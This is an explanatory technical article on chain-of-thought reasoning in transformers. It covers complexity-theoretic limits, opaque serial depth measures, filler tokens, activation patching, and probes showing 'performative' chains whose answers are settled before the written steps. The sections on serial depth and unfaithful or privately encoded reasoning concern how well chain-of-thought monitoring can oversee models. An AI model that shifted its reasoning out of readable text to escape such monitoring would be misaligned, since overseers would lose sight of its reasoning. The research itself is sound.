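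The number of layers therefore limits how many operations a model can do in one forward pass when each needs the result of the one before. If a 32-layer model writes 100 tokens before its answer, a result can pass through as many as 101 × 32 = 3,232 layers in a row. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this number the transformer's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain of thought.

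### Five shuffled cups

Five cups stand in a row and cover balls marked A to E. Someone swaps the cups six times, and the model has to say which ball ends up in fourth position. A written solution gives the arrangement after each swap:

| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 1 and 5 | A E B D C |
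| 4 and 5 | A E B C D |
| 2 and 4 | A C B E D |

The model needs only a few attention lookups to write the fourth letter of the last line. It finds that the final swap exchanged positions 2 and 4, then copies the second letter of the line above, which is E. The six-thousandth swap would need no more layers than the sixth, even though the chain would be 30,000 letters long by then.

A model that answers at once has only the list of swaps. If it applied one swap per layer, it would run out of layers after a few dozen swaps. It can handle longer lists by combining neighbouring swaps in rounds, as the GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on reordering objects appear to do. One round turns six swaps into three rearrangements, and two more reduce those to one. But the number of layers is fixed, while the number of rounds grows with the list, from 10 for 1,024 swaps to 20 for a million.

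Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this problem in which each move can rearrange all five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did well.

Those models had also seen more correct answers in training, since every intermediate arrangement counts as one. To check whether this explained the difference, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same arrangements while reading the list, without feeding the predictions back in. These models did not solve the task well either. The same kind of training was enough for shallow models to add moderately long lists of numbers modulo 7, a task that a model can do in parallel.

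### Which problems fit into a fixed depth?

Theorists describe this limit with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which computes an output from its inputs. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes if any number of gates can run at once.

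| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Problems for circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is, and whose gates can count any number of inputs at once | Multiplying two numbers; sorting a list |
| NC1 | Problems for circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Following five cups through any number of swaps |
| P | Problems that an ordinary program solves in a time that grows only polynomially (as $n^2$ or $n^3$, say, for an input of length $n$) | Solving a system of linear equations |

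The circuits in the first two rows are also limited to polynomial size. Every problem in TC0 is in NC1, and every problem in NC1 is in P. Theorists widely believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved it.

Some tasks look more sequential than they are. Someone checking whether a list contains an odd number of 1s might go through it item by item, but counting gates can process the whole list at once, so the problem is in TC0. The cups are different because a TC0 solution for them would give one for every problem in NC1. This follows from Barrington's 1986 proof that a fixed-depth circuit can translate every problem in NC1 into one about composing rearrangements of five objects. Five is the smallest number of cups for which this holds.

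Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers immediately. They assume log precision, meaning the number of bits in each of the model's internal values grows at most with the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough to tell all the positions apart. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can follow five cups through lists of every length.

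Other assumptions lead to similar limits. *Let Me Think!* (2025) infers from later work that TC0 circuits can closely approximate any fixed-depth transformer with ordinary softmax attention. Li and colleagues proved that fixed-depth transformers fall into a smaller class, AC0, if their numbers have a fixed number of bits and are rounded after every addition, as in real hardware. AC0 circuits can't determine whether a long enough list of bits has an odd or even number of 1s.

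Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train, and suspect that any equally parallel architecture would share the limit. Practical tasks involve the same kind of problem as the cups. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives the examples of following characters through a story, analysing chess moves and executing code.

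### How many written steps are enough?

The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, bound what a transformer can do with $t(n)$ written steps on an input of length $n$:

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big)$$

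TIME stands for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer, can solve within the given number of steps. The tilde means logarithmic factors are ignored. The left side means that a transformer can carry out one Turing machine step per written token. The right side means that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly quadratic time, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

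| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to $n$ | Tracking anything with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal know of no problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li and colleagues' proof shows why so few steps add little. If each of ten written tokens is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the model would have written, so it doesn't have to compute the tokens one at a time.

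For longer chains, Li and colleagues proved that $T$ written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with $T$ gates. In their construction, the vector at each position encodes the type of the next gate and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, the MLP computes the gate's output, and the model writes this output as a token. Even if the gate is deep inside the circuit, its written output is then an ordinary input at the model's bottom layer.

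The construction builds the whole circuit into the position vectors and allows a different transformer for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal use a single transformer for all lengths, but they idealise it. Each attention head averages equally over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, a position can't attend to itself, and the rescaling step can act on a chosen part of the vector.

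Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for evaluating arithmetic expressions in which all numbers are remainders after division by a fixed prime. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth, log-precision transformer can do this for expressions of every length without writing out steps, unless its vectors grow faster than any polynomial in the expression's length. But a five-layer transformer with vectors of constant size can do it by writing out the solution, performing one operation per line and copying the rest.

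Feng and colleagues tested models on arithmetic, equations and two classic programming problems. When models answered directly, their accuracy was usually below 60%. Models trained on written solutions learned the tasks and also handled inputs longer than those in their training data.

More steps keep adding power beyond the linear case. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable number of steps $r(n)$ that is at least $n$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

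$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}\big(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}\big)$$

For example, models can solve some problems in $n^{1.01}$ steps that they can't solve in any number of steps proportional to $n$. This result relies on a 1965 theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time, so it holds whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ.

Translating that theorem directly into written steps gives only a rough result, that $r(n)^9$ steps can compute more than $r(n)$ steps. Le and colleagues sharpened it by padding the inputs with blank symbols, which makes the same chain of thought shorter relative to its input. This shows that if one slight increase in the exponent made no difference, the next wouldn't either. Repeating the argument would eventually contradict the rough result, so a slight increase must make a difference. The proof doesn't identify a practical problem that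 needs the extra steps, and it doesn't apply to chains shorter than the input.

A transformer can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on the number of steps it writes, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results. But the number of steps can be too large to be practical. If a problem needs $n^3$ written steps for an input of $n$ tokens, an input of 1,000 tokens requires a billion steps.

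### What the theorems leave open

Theorems about TC0 concern inputs that grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that transformers may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) calls a solution a "shortcut" if its depth grows more slowly than the input, such as repeatedly combining moves in pairs. LLaMA 3 8B has 32 layers. If each round of combining took three layers, ten rounds would fit, which is enough in principle for 1,024 swaps without a written step. A model that fails at 20 swaps has therefore not reached the limit in the theorems, and more likely never learned the shortcut.

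The theorems also describe what some setting of the weights could do, whether or not training would find it. So although a transformer with polynomially many steps can solve every problem in P, a particular chatbot may still make a mistake partway through its solution and never recover.

A chain of thought can improve answers even to questions that need very little serial computation. A two-hop factual question needs only two lookups, however long the prompt is, so the TC0 results don't rule out a model with dozens of layers answering it. Models still have trouble with such questions, sometimes because they identify the bridge entity in too late a layer to complete the second lookup. Writing down the entity's name then helps by letting the model process it from the bottom layer.

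### Measuring opaque serial depth

A limit on unwritten computation also matters for monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought, because reasoning that needs more serial steps than one pass allows has to go through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit using opaque serial depth, defined as the length of the longest computation between two interpretable points.

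The Google DeepMind researchers count basic operations rather than layers, because one layer can contain much more work than another. A basic operation either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function such as ReLU to one number. Adding eight numbers takes three levels of these operations: four sums at once, then two, then one.

Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

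1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2.
2. Each unit in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the products in two levels and applies ReLU, for a depth of 4.
3. The output multiplies and adds in the same way, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Strictly speaking, the depth of a model is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated them by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths:

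| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. A single multiplication inside an attention head adds to the depth, and retrieving a fact may take hundreds or thousands of such operations, so depth is not a count of reasoning steps.

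The result depends on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to whoever applies the measure. For Gemma, they chose the input and output tokens. For other cases, they suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a point's contents, or asking whether training pushed those contents to resemble human text without strong pressure toward anything else.

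Redwood Research proposed a more specific rule for this choice. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, accept a point as a bottleneck only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires three things:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible outputs still consist of tokens with meanings from that training. Newly invented symbols and vectors don't qualify.
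- Nobody has converted the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its own activations.

A chain of thought garbled during reinforcement learning still counts under this rule. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that a company can calculate the depth before it trains the model. Low depth by their measure therefore guarantees only that long reasoning passes through tokens, not that people can read them.

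They bound the depth of Gemma 3 1B at 1,954. Each of its 22 layers with a sliding attention window has a depth of 73, each of the 4 layers that attend to the whole text has a depth of 79, and choosing the output token adds 32:

$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954$$

This is less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490 for the same model, mostly because the two teams count operations differently. In Redwood's version, one gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so it can multiply, add and apply ReLU in a single step. It can also take four 16-bit numbers as input by packing them in pairs. Comparisons between models make sense only if they use the same version.

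Even then, the measure can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers runs a long rescaling procedure twice on just 16 numbers. These procedures add 12,200 to the depth, although they have no learned weights and can't carry out reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition.

Depth has grown slowly in ordinary transformers. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that it would rise by about 22% a year if current trends continued, and they find no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the computation in GPT-6 Astra is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it. Designs that feed activations back into the model could increase depth far more.

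### Why dots don't replace reasoning

If the benefit comes from extra passes, a model might gain as much from writing a row of dots before its answer as from writing out steps. Researchers call such tokens filler tokens, or pause tokens if they use a special symbol added to the vocabulary for this purpose. Each one adds a column of hidden states that later columns can read.

Those columns can do useful work in parallel. Suppose the model has to find which two of 20 numbers add up to 100. There are 190 pairs, so 190 filler columns could each check one pair, and the last column could pick the one that works. In the cups problem, extra columns could combine different groups of swaps at the same time, but merging the groups still takes successive rounds, each needing higher layers than the last.

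A dot can't shorten that sequence because it is the same token whatever its column has computed. Unlike the written arrangement "C B E D A", it carries no result into the bottom of the next column.

The formula behind Google DeepMind's bound for Gemma 3 1B shows the size of the difference. For a text of $T$ tokens, the depth of one pass is at most

$$4370 + 8 \log_2 T$$

Adding 500 dots to a 500-token prompt doubles $T$ and raises the bound by 8, because attention has more values to sum. By comparison, a single reasoning token that carries a result into a new pass extends the possible chain by more than 4,000. The dots also don't lift the TC0 limit if their number grows polynomially with the input, because the circuit that simulates the model still grows only polynomially and its depth stays fixed.

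Li and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to write one dot for each token a solution would have needed. The model did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues say their theory explains this result, but the theory rules out only a gain in serial computation, so the model must also have failed to use the extra columns for parallel work.

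Training can teach a model to use extra tokens for computation, as when GPT-2 learned to multiply numbers padded with zeros. Parallel computation across such tokens could also explain why adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt improved GPT-6 Astra's answers to mathematics problems.

Adding the same filler numbers to questions with different structures can test the explanation. Filler should help most where a model can check many possibilities independently, and much less on a strict chain of lookups, like the one from Einstein's birth city to the chemical element. In such a chain, an extra column can't begin the next lookup until some column has finished the previous one, and by then only the higher layers are left.

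## What carries a chain of thought forward, the words or the activations?

A transformer computes each new token from the activations at earlier positions, and the text completely determines those activations. In that sense, the words always carry a chain of thought forward. But attention operates on the hidden states computed at each word's position, and these can encode far more than the word's meaning.

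Suppose a model is adding up minutes on a clock and has just written "15". Before the first layer, the activations at that token encode only the number. In later layers, they may also encode the next number to add or a guess at the final answer. If later steps use only the written 15, they should work just as well after a paraphrase that keeps the number, but worse if a dot replaces it. If they use what the model has computed at that token, the activations at a dot could also pass on a result.

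### Written steps as a state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that a chain of thought is the stored state of a computation and need not be an explanation of it. They describe the writing process with one rule:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's text, $M$ is the model together with the sampler, and $\oplus$ appends the new token. Only the resulting text passes from one round to the next.

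One analogy for the model is a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, but they might also do several sums in their head before writing one number, or use abbreviations that nobody else understands. Someone reading the board could easily misunderstand how they solved the problem.

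The comparison is imperfect because the person starts each round with only the words, while a transformer also has the hidden states from all earlier rounds. The text determines these states, but a new column can use them without recomputing them. It is as if each word on the board came with the person's mental notes from writing it, except that notes made late in one round can be used only late in the next.

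A second example in the paper is the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_0 = 1, \qquad C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

A program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, one number at a time. It needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list doesn't contain the formula. If the program computed two numbers per round and wrote only the second, its output would be 1, 5, 42. If it instead wrote every number but added 10 to each one, and subtracted 10 whenever it read one back, its output would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. So a reader may be wrong to assume that the text contains the whole computation, or that the program uses the symbols in their ordinary sense.

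The rule for $S_{k+1}$ holds for any transformer and any text, so it doesn't show whether real models use words in their ordinary sense or as a private code. Levy and colleagues consider the hypothesis that models favour the ordinary sense because they learn from a huge amount of human text, in which conclusions usually follow from what the words mean. Under this hypothesis, a private code would go against those patterns or require extra computation. If it is right, a written step is both a stored state and reasoning in the ordinary sense, so "15" stands for 15 and the next line follows from it. But training that rewards only the final answer doesn't directly constrain what the words before it mean.

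### One step of addition

Small models provide the clearest evidence, because researchers can trace most of their computation. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) studied tasks in which a model goes through a list item by item and writes its result after each. They worked out how a two-layer transformer could do this, then checked whether trained models did the same.

Adding minutes on a clock, where 60 becomes 0, is a task of this kind. With the inputs 25, 50 and 40, the model should write 25, 15 and 55. Suppose it has written the first two results:

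| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 25 | 50 | 40 | end of input | 25 | 15 | ? |

The column at position 6 has to produce the next result:

1. In layer 1, attention finds the end-of-input marker and fetches its position, 4. The residual stream already encodes the column's own position, 6.
2. The MLP in layer 1 computes 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the model needs the third input.
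3. In layer 2, attention looks up position 3 and fetches 40.
4. The residual stream still encodes the column's own token, 15. The MLP in layer 2 combines 15 and 40 into 55.

Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. In their original circuit, the head fetches the next input, although Pan and colleagues describe such heads as fetching the model's previous result. The previous result is the newest token, so it enters at the bottom of the column without attention. The circuit also doesn't use anything the model computed above the earlier "25". Here the written word carries the chain by itself, so changing the 15 to 16 should make the model write 56.

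The models had one attention head per layer and were trained on lists of up to 32 items. In models trained to copy a list or to find whether a sum is odd or even, the attention patterns matched the circuit. For a given list length, these patterns hardly changed with the items. Attention therefore seems to keep the model's place in the list, while the last MLP applies the rule for the task. To test this, the researchers took a model trained to copy lists and retrained only its second MLP on the odd-or-even task, and the model reached 100% accuracy.

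Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked more closely at how MLPs apply the rule. They trained larger models on three tasks with 60 possible states each, including addition on the clock and a version of the five-cups problem. To analyse the circuit for the five-cups task, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from a prompt with a different correct result.

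The last few MLPs above the newest token had a large effect, as did the first MLP above the current input. The attention heads had little effect. But only attention can bring the input to the newest column, so perhaps several heads do this and replacing one of them changes little.

The last MLP accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct result's score. The 60 possible inputs and 60 possible previous results form 3,600 pairs, and 60 of those pairs lead to each new result. Many neurons were active mainly for the pairs that lead to one result. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to a result this way, 80% in the one below and 39% in the one below that. If the model handles the clock in the same way, a neuron for 55 responds to 15 and 40, to 20 and 35, and to 58 other pairs. The researchers therefore describe the model as containing a finite-state automaton, a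 machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them.

The model could still have ignored its written results and worked out each new one from the inputs. To test this, the researchers divided the possible inputs into groups and drew each training list from a single group. A shortcut based only on the inputs should fail on lists that mix groups, but the model handled them perfectly. A version that used pause tokens instead of written results failed on longer lists even without this grouping. On these tasks, both the content and the number of the written words matter.

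Researchers know less about how these mechanisms work in large language models. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Llama-2, a 2023 model, answering multi-step questions about how categories are related. In that study, Dutta and colleagues identified attention heads in early layers that move information between tokens. Such heads could fetch the premises for the next step, but finding them doesn't show whether that step also uses the previous written conclusion.

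### Editing the text

To test whether a larger model uses the plain meaning of the words in its chain of thought, researchers can change the chain and let the model continue. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Edit | Expected if later steps use the plain meaning | Possible reasons for a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Change an intermediate value | Later steps use the new value | The model ignores the value or recomputes it from the question |
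| Paraphrase a step | Same answer | The exact wording carries extra information |
| Replace the steps with dots | Accuracy falls to the level of direct answers | The model computes in the extra columns |
| Replace a sentence with another the model might have written | The answer changes only if the new sentence differs in content | Later steps depend on the wording, or make up for the change |

The early experiment with dots fits the view that the words help through their plain meaning, since the model gained nothing from the extra columns alone. Other results fit this view less well. Levy and colleagues cite several studies, including Lanham and colleagues (2023), in which models disregarded specific details of the reasoning they had written. They also cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately.

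Neither result shows that models use a private code. A model that ignores a changed number may have taken the correct one from the question, as a person would correct an obvious typing error. A model trained to write irrelevant text may have learned to use its extra columns for parallel work, or may not need them. The results do show that a correct answer after a chain of thought doesn't prove that the model used the reasoning written there.

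Deleting a sentence or adding an error also makes the text less like what the model would write, which could disrupt the model for other reasons. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reduces this problem by resampling. Researchers cut the chain just before a sentence, have the model write many new continuations, and compare their final answers with those from continuations that keep the sentence. If 90% of continuations are correct with the original sentence and 50% without it, the sentence matters for that problem. If the figures are about the same, the model can usually reach the answer some other way, or will write something equivalent a few lines later.

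Every edit to the text also changes the hidden states above the new words. Editing experiments can therefore show which parts of a chain matter, but they can't separate a word's meaning from whatever else the model has computed at that word's position. To separate the two, researchers have to keep the words the same and change the activations.

### The same dots with different activations

Dots are well suited to such a test because they have no relevant meaning. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a model had to recall a number, such as how many legs a spider has, and add a given number to it, such as seven. A row of dots separated the question from the answer. The researchers paired each of 500 questions with another that had the same number to add but a different fact to recall. They then copied the keys and values at the dot positions from one run into the other.

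The transplant changed only positions where the text was the same, but the answer to the other question rose by hundreds of places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model was therefore using something it had computed above the dots. Most of the changed answers, though, were wrong for both questions. Information from the original question still reached the final column by other routes, so the transplanted values may have conflicted with it.

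In the test with two facts to recall and 50 dots, it also mattered which positions were copied. Copying the activations at every dot raised the other question's answer from about 88th place to 18th. The researchers had found 12 positions where they could most often decode the first fact, and copying only those produced 93% of the improvement. Copying the other 41 positions raised the answer by only 12 places and never made the model choose it.

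Later columns can thus use results that were never written down. Writing a number down still helps, because it is then available from the bottom layer.

### Copying a state into a direct answer

Hidden states from an ordinary chain of thought also influence answers when researchers copy them into another prompt. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, once with written steps and once with a direct prompt that asked for only the final number. They then copied a single hidden state from the chain of thought into the last position of the direct prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

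Without the patch, LLaMA got 8.7% of direct answers right and Qwen got 19.8%, compared with 84.6% and 89.2% with written steps. For over 99% of the problems, at least one copied state led to the right answer, and these included nearly all the problems that LLaMA's own chain had got wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that a failed chain's hidden states often still contain the solution.

This test is very lenient because each problem needs only one successful patch. LLaMA's chains were about 170 tokens long, and the researchers patched roughly half of its 32 layers, so each problem had more than 2,500 chances to succeed. When they replaced successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still worked. This suggests that the content of the copied state matters in most cases, but some problems may have been solved by luck.

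What the models wrote after the patch gives a better idea of what the state had transferred. The direct prompt told them not to show steps, but they often did so anyway. For LLaMA, accuracy depended strongly on the form of the output:

| Output after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning in sentences | 62.5% |
| Equations with few words | 51.8% |
| One shortened step | 36.6% |
| Answer only | 10.8% |

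When LLaMA gave only an answer, the patch barely improved its accuracy. The copied states seem to help mostly by getting the model to write out the steps.

The best states to copy came from early in the chain. When the model had enough room to write, copying the state from a single location in the first quarter worked for up to 80% of problems. That location was chosen because it worked for the most problems. No single later location worked for more than 24%. A state at the start of the chain comes before nearly all the written work, so the simplest explanation is that it carries a tendency to reason in writing.

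The differences between word types support the same conclusion. In LLaMA, copying the state for a verb worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the result of a calculation and 13.2% for a number going into one. If the main benefit came from copying a finished result, the states for results should have worked more often.

In five of the ten outputs printed in the paper, the new text starts with the word whose state the researchers copied, such as "find" or "splitting". All five patches were at layer 13 or higher. These patches may therefore have much the same effect as typing the first word of a written solution. Researchers could check this by typing that word at the start of the answer without patching any activations.

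This would also explain many of the successes on problems that the original chain got wrong. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The original chain calculated 145% of 200 as 29. With the state for "find" patched in, the model calculated 45% of 200 as 90 and reached the correct total of 490 fruits. It may simply have tried again and avoided the mistake.

In about 82% of comparisons, the correct chain contained a higher share of useful states than the incorrect one. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) reports that hidden states in reasoning models change more from token to token in correct chains than in incorrect ones. *How Hard Does It Think?* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some steps in incorrect chains show less change from layer to layer. These are correlations, so they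 could reflect easier problems or more confident answers.

### One rotation per question

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the experiment to 25 tasks, including logic, dates and film recommendations as well as arithmetic. They copied states only from late layers. On average, 17% of the states from LLaMA's chains and 28% of those from Qwen's produced a correct answer when copied into the direct run.

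For each question, they averaged the states that had worked, $c^{+}$, and those that had failed, $c^{-}$, and combined them into a direction:

$$d \propto c^{+} - 0.5\, c^{-}$$

They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along $d$ without changing its length. They did this once, at one layer, before the model wrote its first word.

| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
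|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Rotation toward the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotation toward the question's failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Rotation toward the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

After the rotation toward the question's own direction, the models generated 19 tokens on average, about a tenth the length of a normal chain of thought. They also correctly answered 64% to 70% of the questions they had got wrong both with and without a chain of thought.

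These gains depend on knowing the right answer in advance. The researchers derived each direction from states that, when copied, produced the answer in the answer key, which the model doesn't have. When they trained a separate predictor to guess the direction from the prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of direct answers. The experiment therefore shows that changing one hidden state can lead the model to the right answer, but not that the model could find that change itself.

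On yes-or-no questions, the direction may only push the model toward one answer. If the correct answer is "Yes", the successful states are the ones that make the model answer "Yes", and their average will probably do the same, whether or not any of them encodes a reason. If the correct answer is "No", the direction points the other way. Averaging over many questions would largely cancel out these opposite directions, which could explain why the average direction for a task didn't help.

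Late layers already encode much of the next word, so finding the answer there would not be surprising. On a task about true or false logical expressions, both models reached 100% accuracy with the rotation and wrote only two or three tokens. When the researchers instead rotated LLaMA's state toward the failed states, its accuracy fell to 7%. This suggests that many of the failed states encoded the wrong answer, since a model that simply lacked the answer should be right about half the time. However, outputs without a readable answer also counted as errors.

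Arithmetic doesn't fit this explanation as well, because the models still wrote 39 to 66 tokens after the rotation on the two tasks that required calculations. In one problem, Ali has \$21 and receives half of Leila's \$100. LLaMA's direct answer was 121, but after the rotation it wrote that \$21 plus \$50 is \$71. The rotated state could have encoded the 50, the plan for the calculation or the final answer.

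Part of the gain in arithmetic comes from making the model more likely to write out the calculation, whatever the question. The average direction for the task contains little about any particular question, yet it raised LLaMA's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multi-step sums. Each question's own direction raised these scores to 86% and 82%, so it must also contain something specific to the question. Applying the logit lens to that direction could show whether this includes the final number.

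Once the model has started on the right calculation, its later activations must change with the words it writes. When the researchers rotated the state at every new token fully toward the average of the successful states, accuracy fell to 6% in both models and the outputs grew to more than 100 tokens. When they applied the same rotation only once, before the first word, accuracy was 80% for LLaMA and 82% for Qwen.

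## Do the written steps match what the activations show?

Sometimes the activations determine the answer before the written reasoning reaches it, so the written steps didn't produce the answer. In other cases, the problem needs more sequential operations than one forward pass allows, and the model can't find the answer without writing some of them down. The written reasoning can look similar in both cases.

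A chain of thought is faithful if it states the considerations that produced the answer. Steps written after the model has reached its answer can still be faithful, because they may state those considerations accurately. Researchers therefore have to test separately when the model reached its answer and whether the chain is faithful.

### Steps that follow the answer and steps that produce it

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first case. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. A probe on its activations predicted option B with over 90% confidence as soon as the prompt ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. The researchers call such a chain of thought performative.

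The five shuffled cups illustrate the second case. The small transformers that mostly guessed when they had to answer at once had no settled answer before they wrote the steps. Suppose someone changes the arrangement written after the second swap from "C B E D A" to "C B D E A". If the model continues from the edited line, it will end with "A C B D E" and name D as the fourth ball instead of E.

Many chains fall between these extremes. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, it at first leaned toward the answer that would be right in Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model discussed the options. At step 38, the model began discussing the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. High confidence partway through a chain can therefore be temporary.

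### Decoding the final answer early

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. The first was a probe that learned which positions to weight most heavily. The second, forced answering, cut the chain short and made the model answer immediately. The third was a monitor, another language model that read the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer.

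On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA Diamond, a set of harder science questions, the accuracy of all three started low and improved gradually.

| | MMLU-Redux (easier) | GPQA Diamond (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on DeepSeek-R1, averaged over positions | 88% | 68% |
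| Difference in rate of improvement, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| Difference in rate of improvement, GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The last two rows compare how quickly the probe and the monitor improve as the chain grows. A value near zero means that both improve at about the same rate. By this measure, GPT-OSS's chains were partly performative even on the harder questions.

The pattern fits earlier evidence on where written steps are useful. Pan and colleagues describe an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which written steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and far less on other tasks.

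The difficulty of a question also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, average probe accuracy was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for DeepSeek-R1. A larger model may be able to immediately answer a question that a smaller one has to work through in writing.

The probe could also be solving the question itself, as strong decoders can. To test for this, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28%, about chance. This control is weak because random labels teach a probe nothing that applies to new questions, so even a probe capable of solving them would fail. Forced answering is better evidence because the model itself supplies the answer. It shows that the answer was available early, though the model might still have changed it later.

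The monitor's instructions also make a gap more likely. It was told not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear direction, so it had to withhold even an obvious answer until the chain of thought pointed to that answer.

Some of the hesitation in these chains does seem genuine. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions, the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps in chains where the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5% of steps in other chains. This twofold difference is too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in confidence. Attempts to match individual moments to shifts in the probe's confidence gave inconsistent results.

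### Predicting whether a chain will succeed

Other probes predict whether an answer will be correct, without identifying the answer itself. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on unfinished chains for three sets of mathematics problems. They selected the problems so that half the chains led to correct answers, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they trained BERT to make the same prediction from the text alone. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

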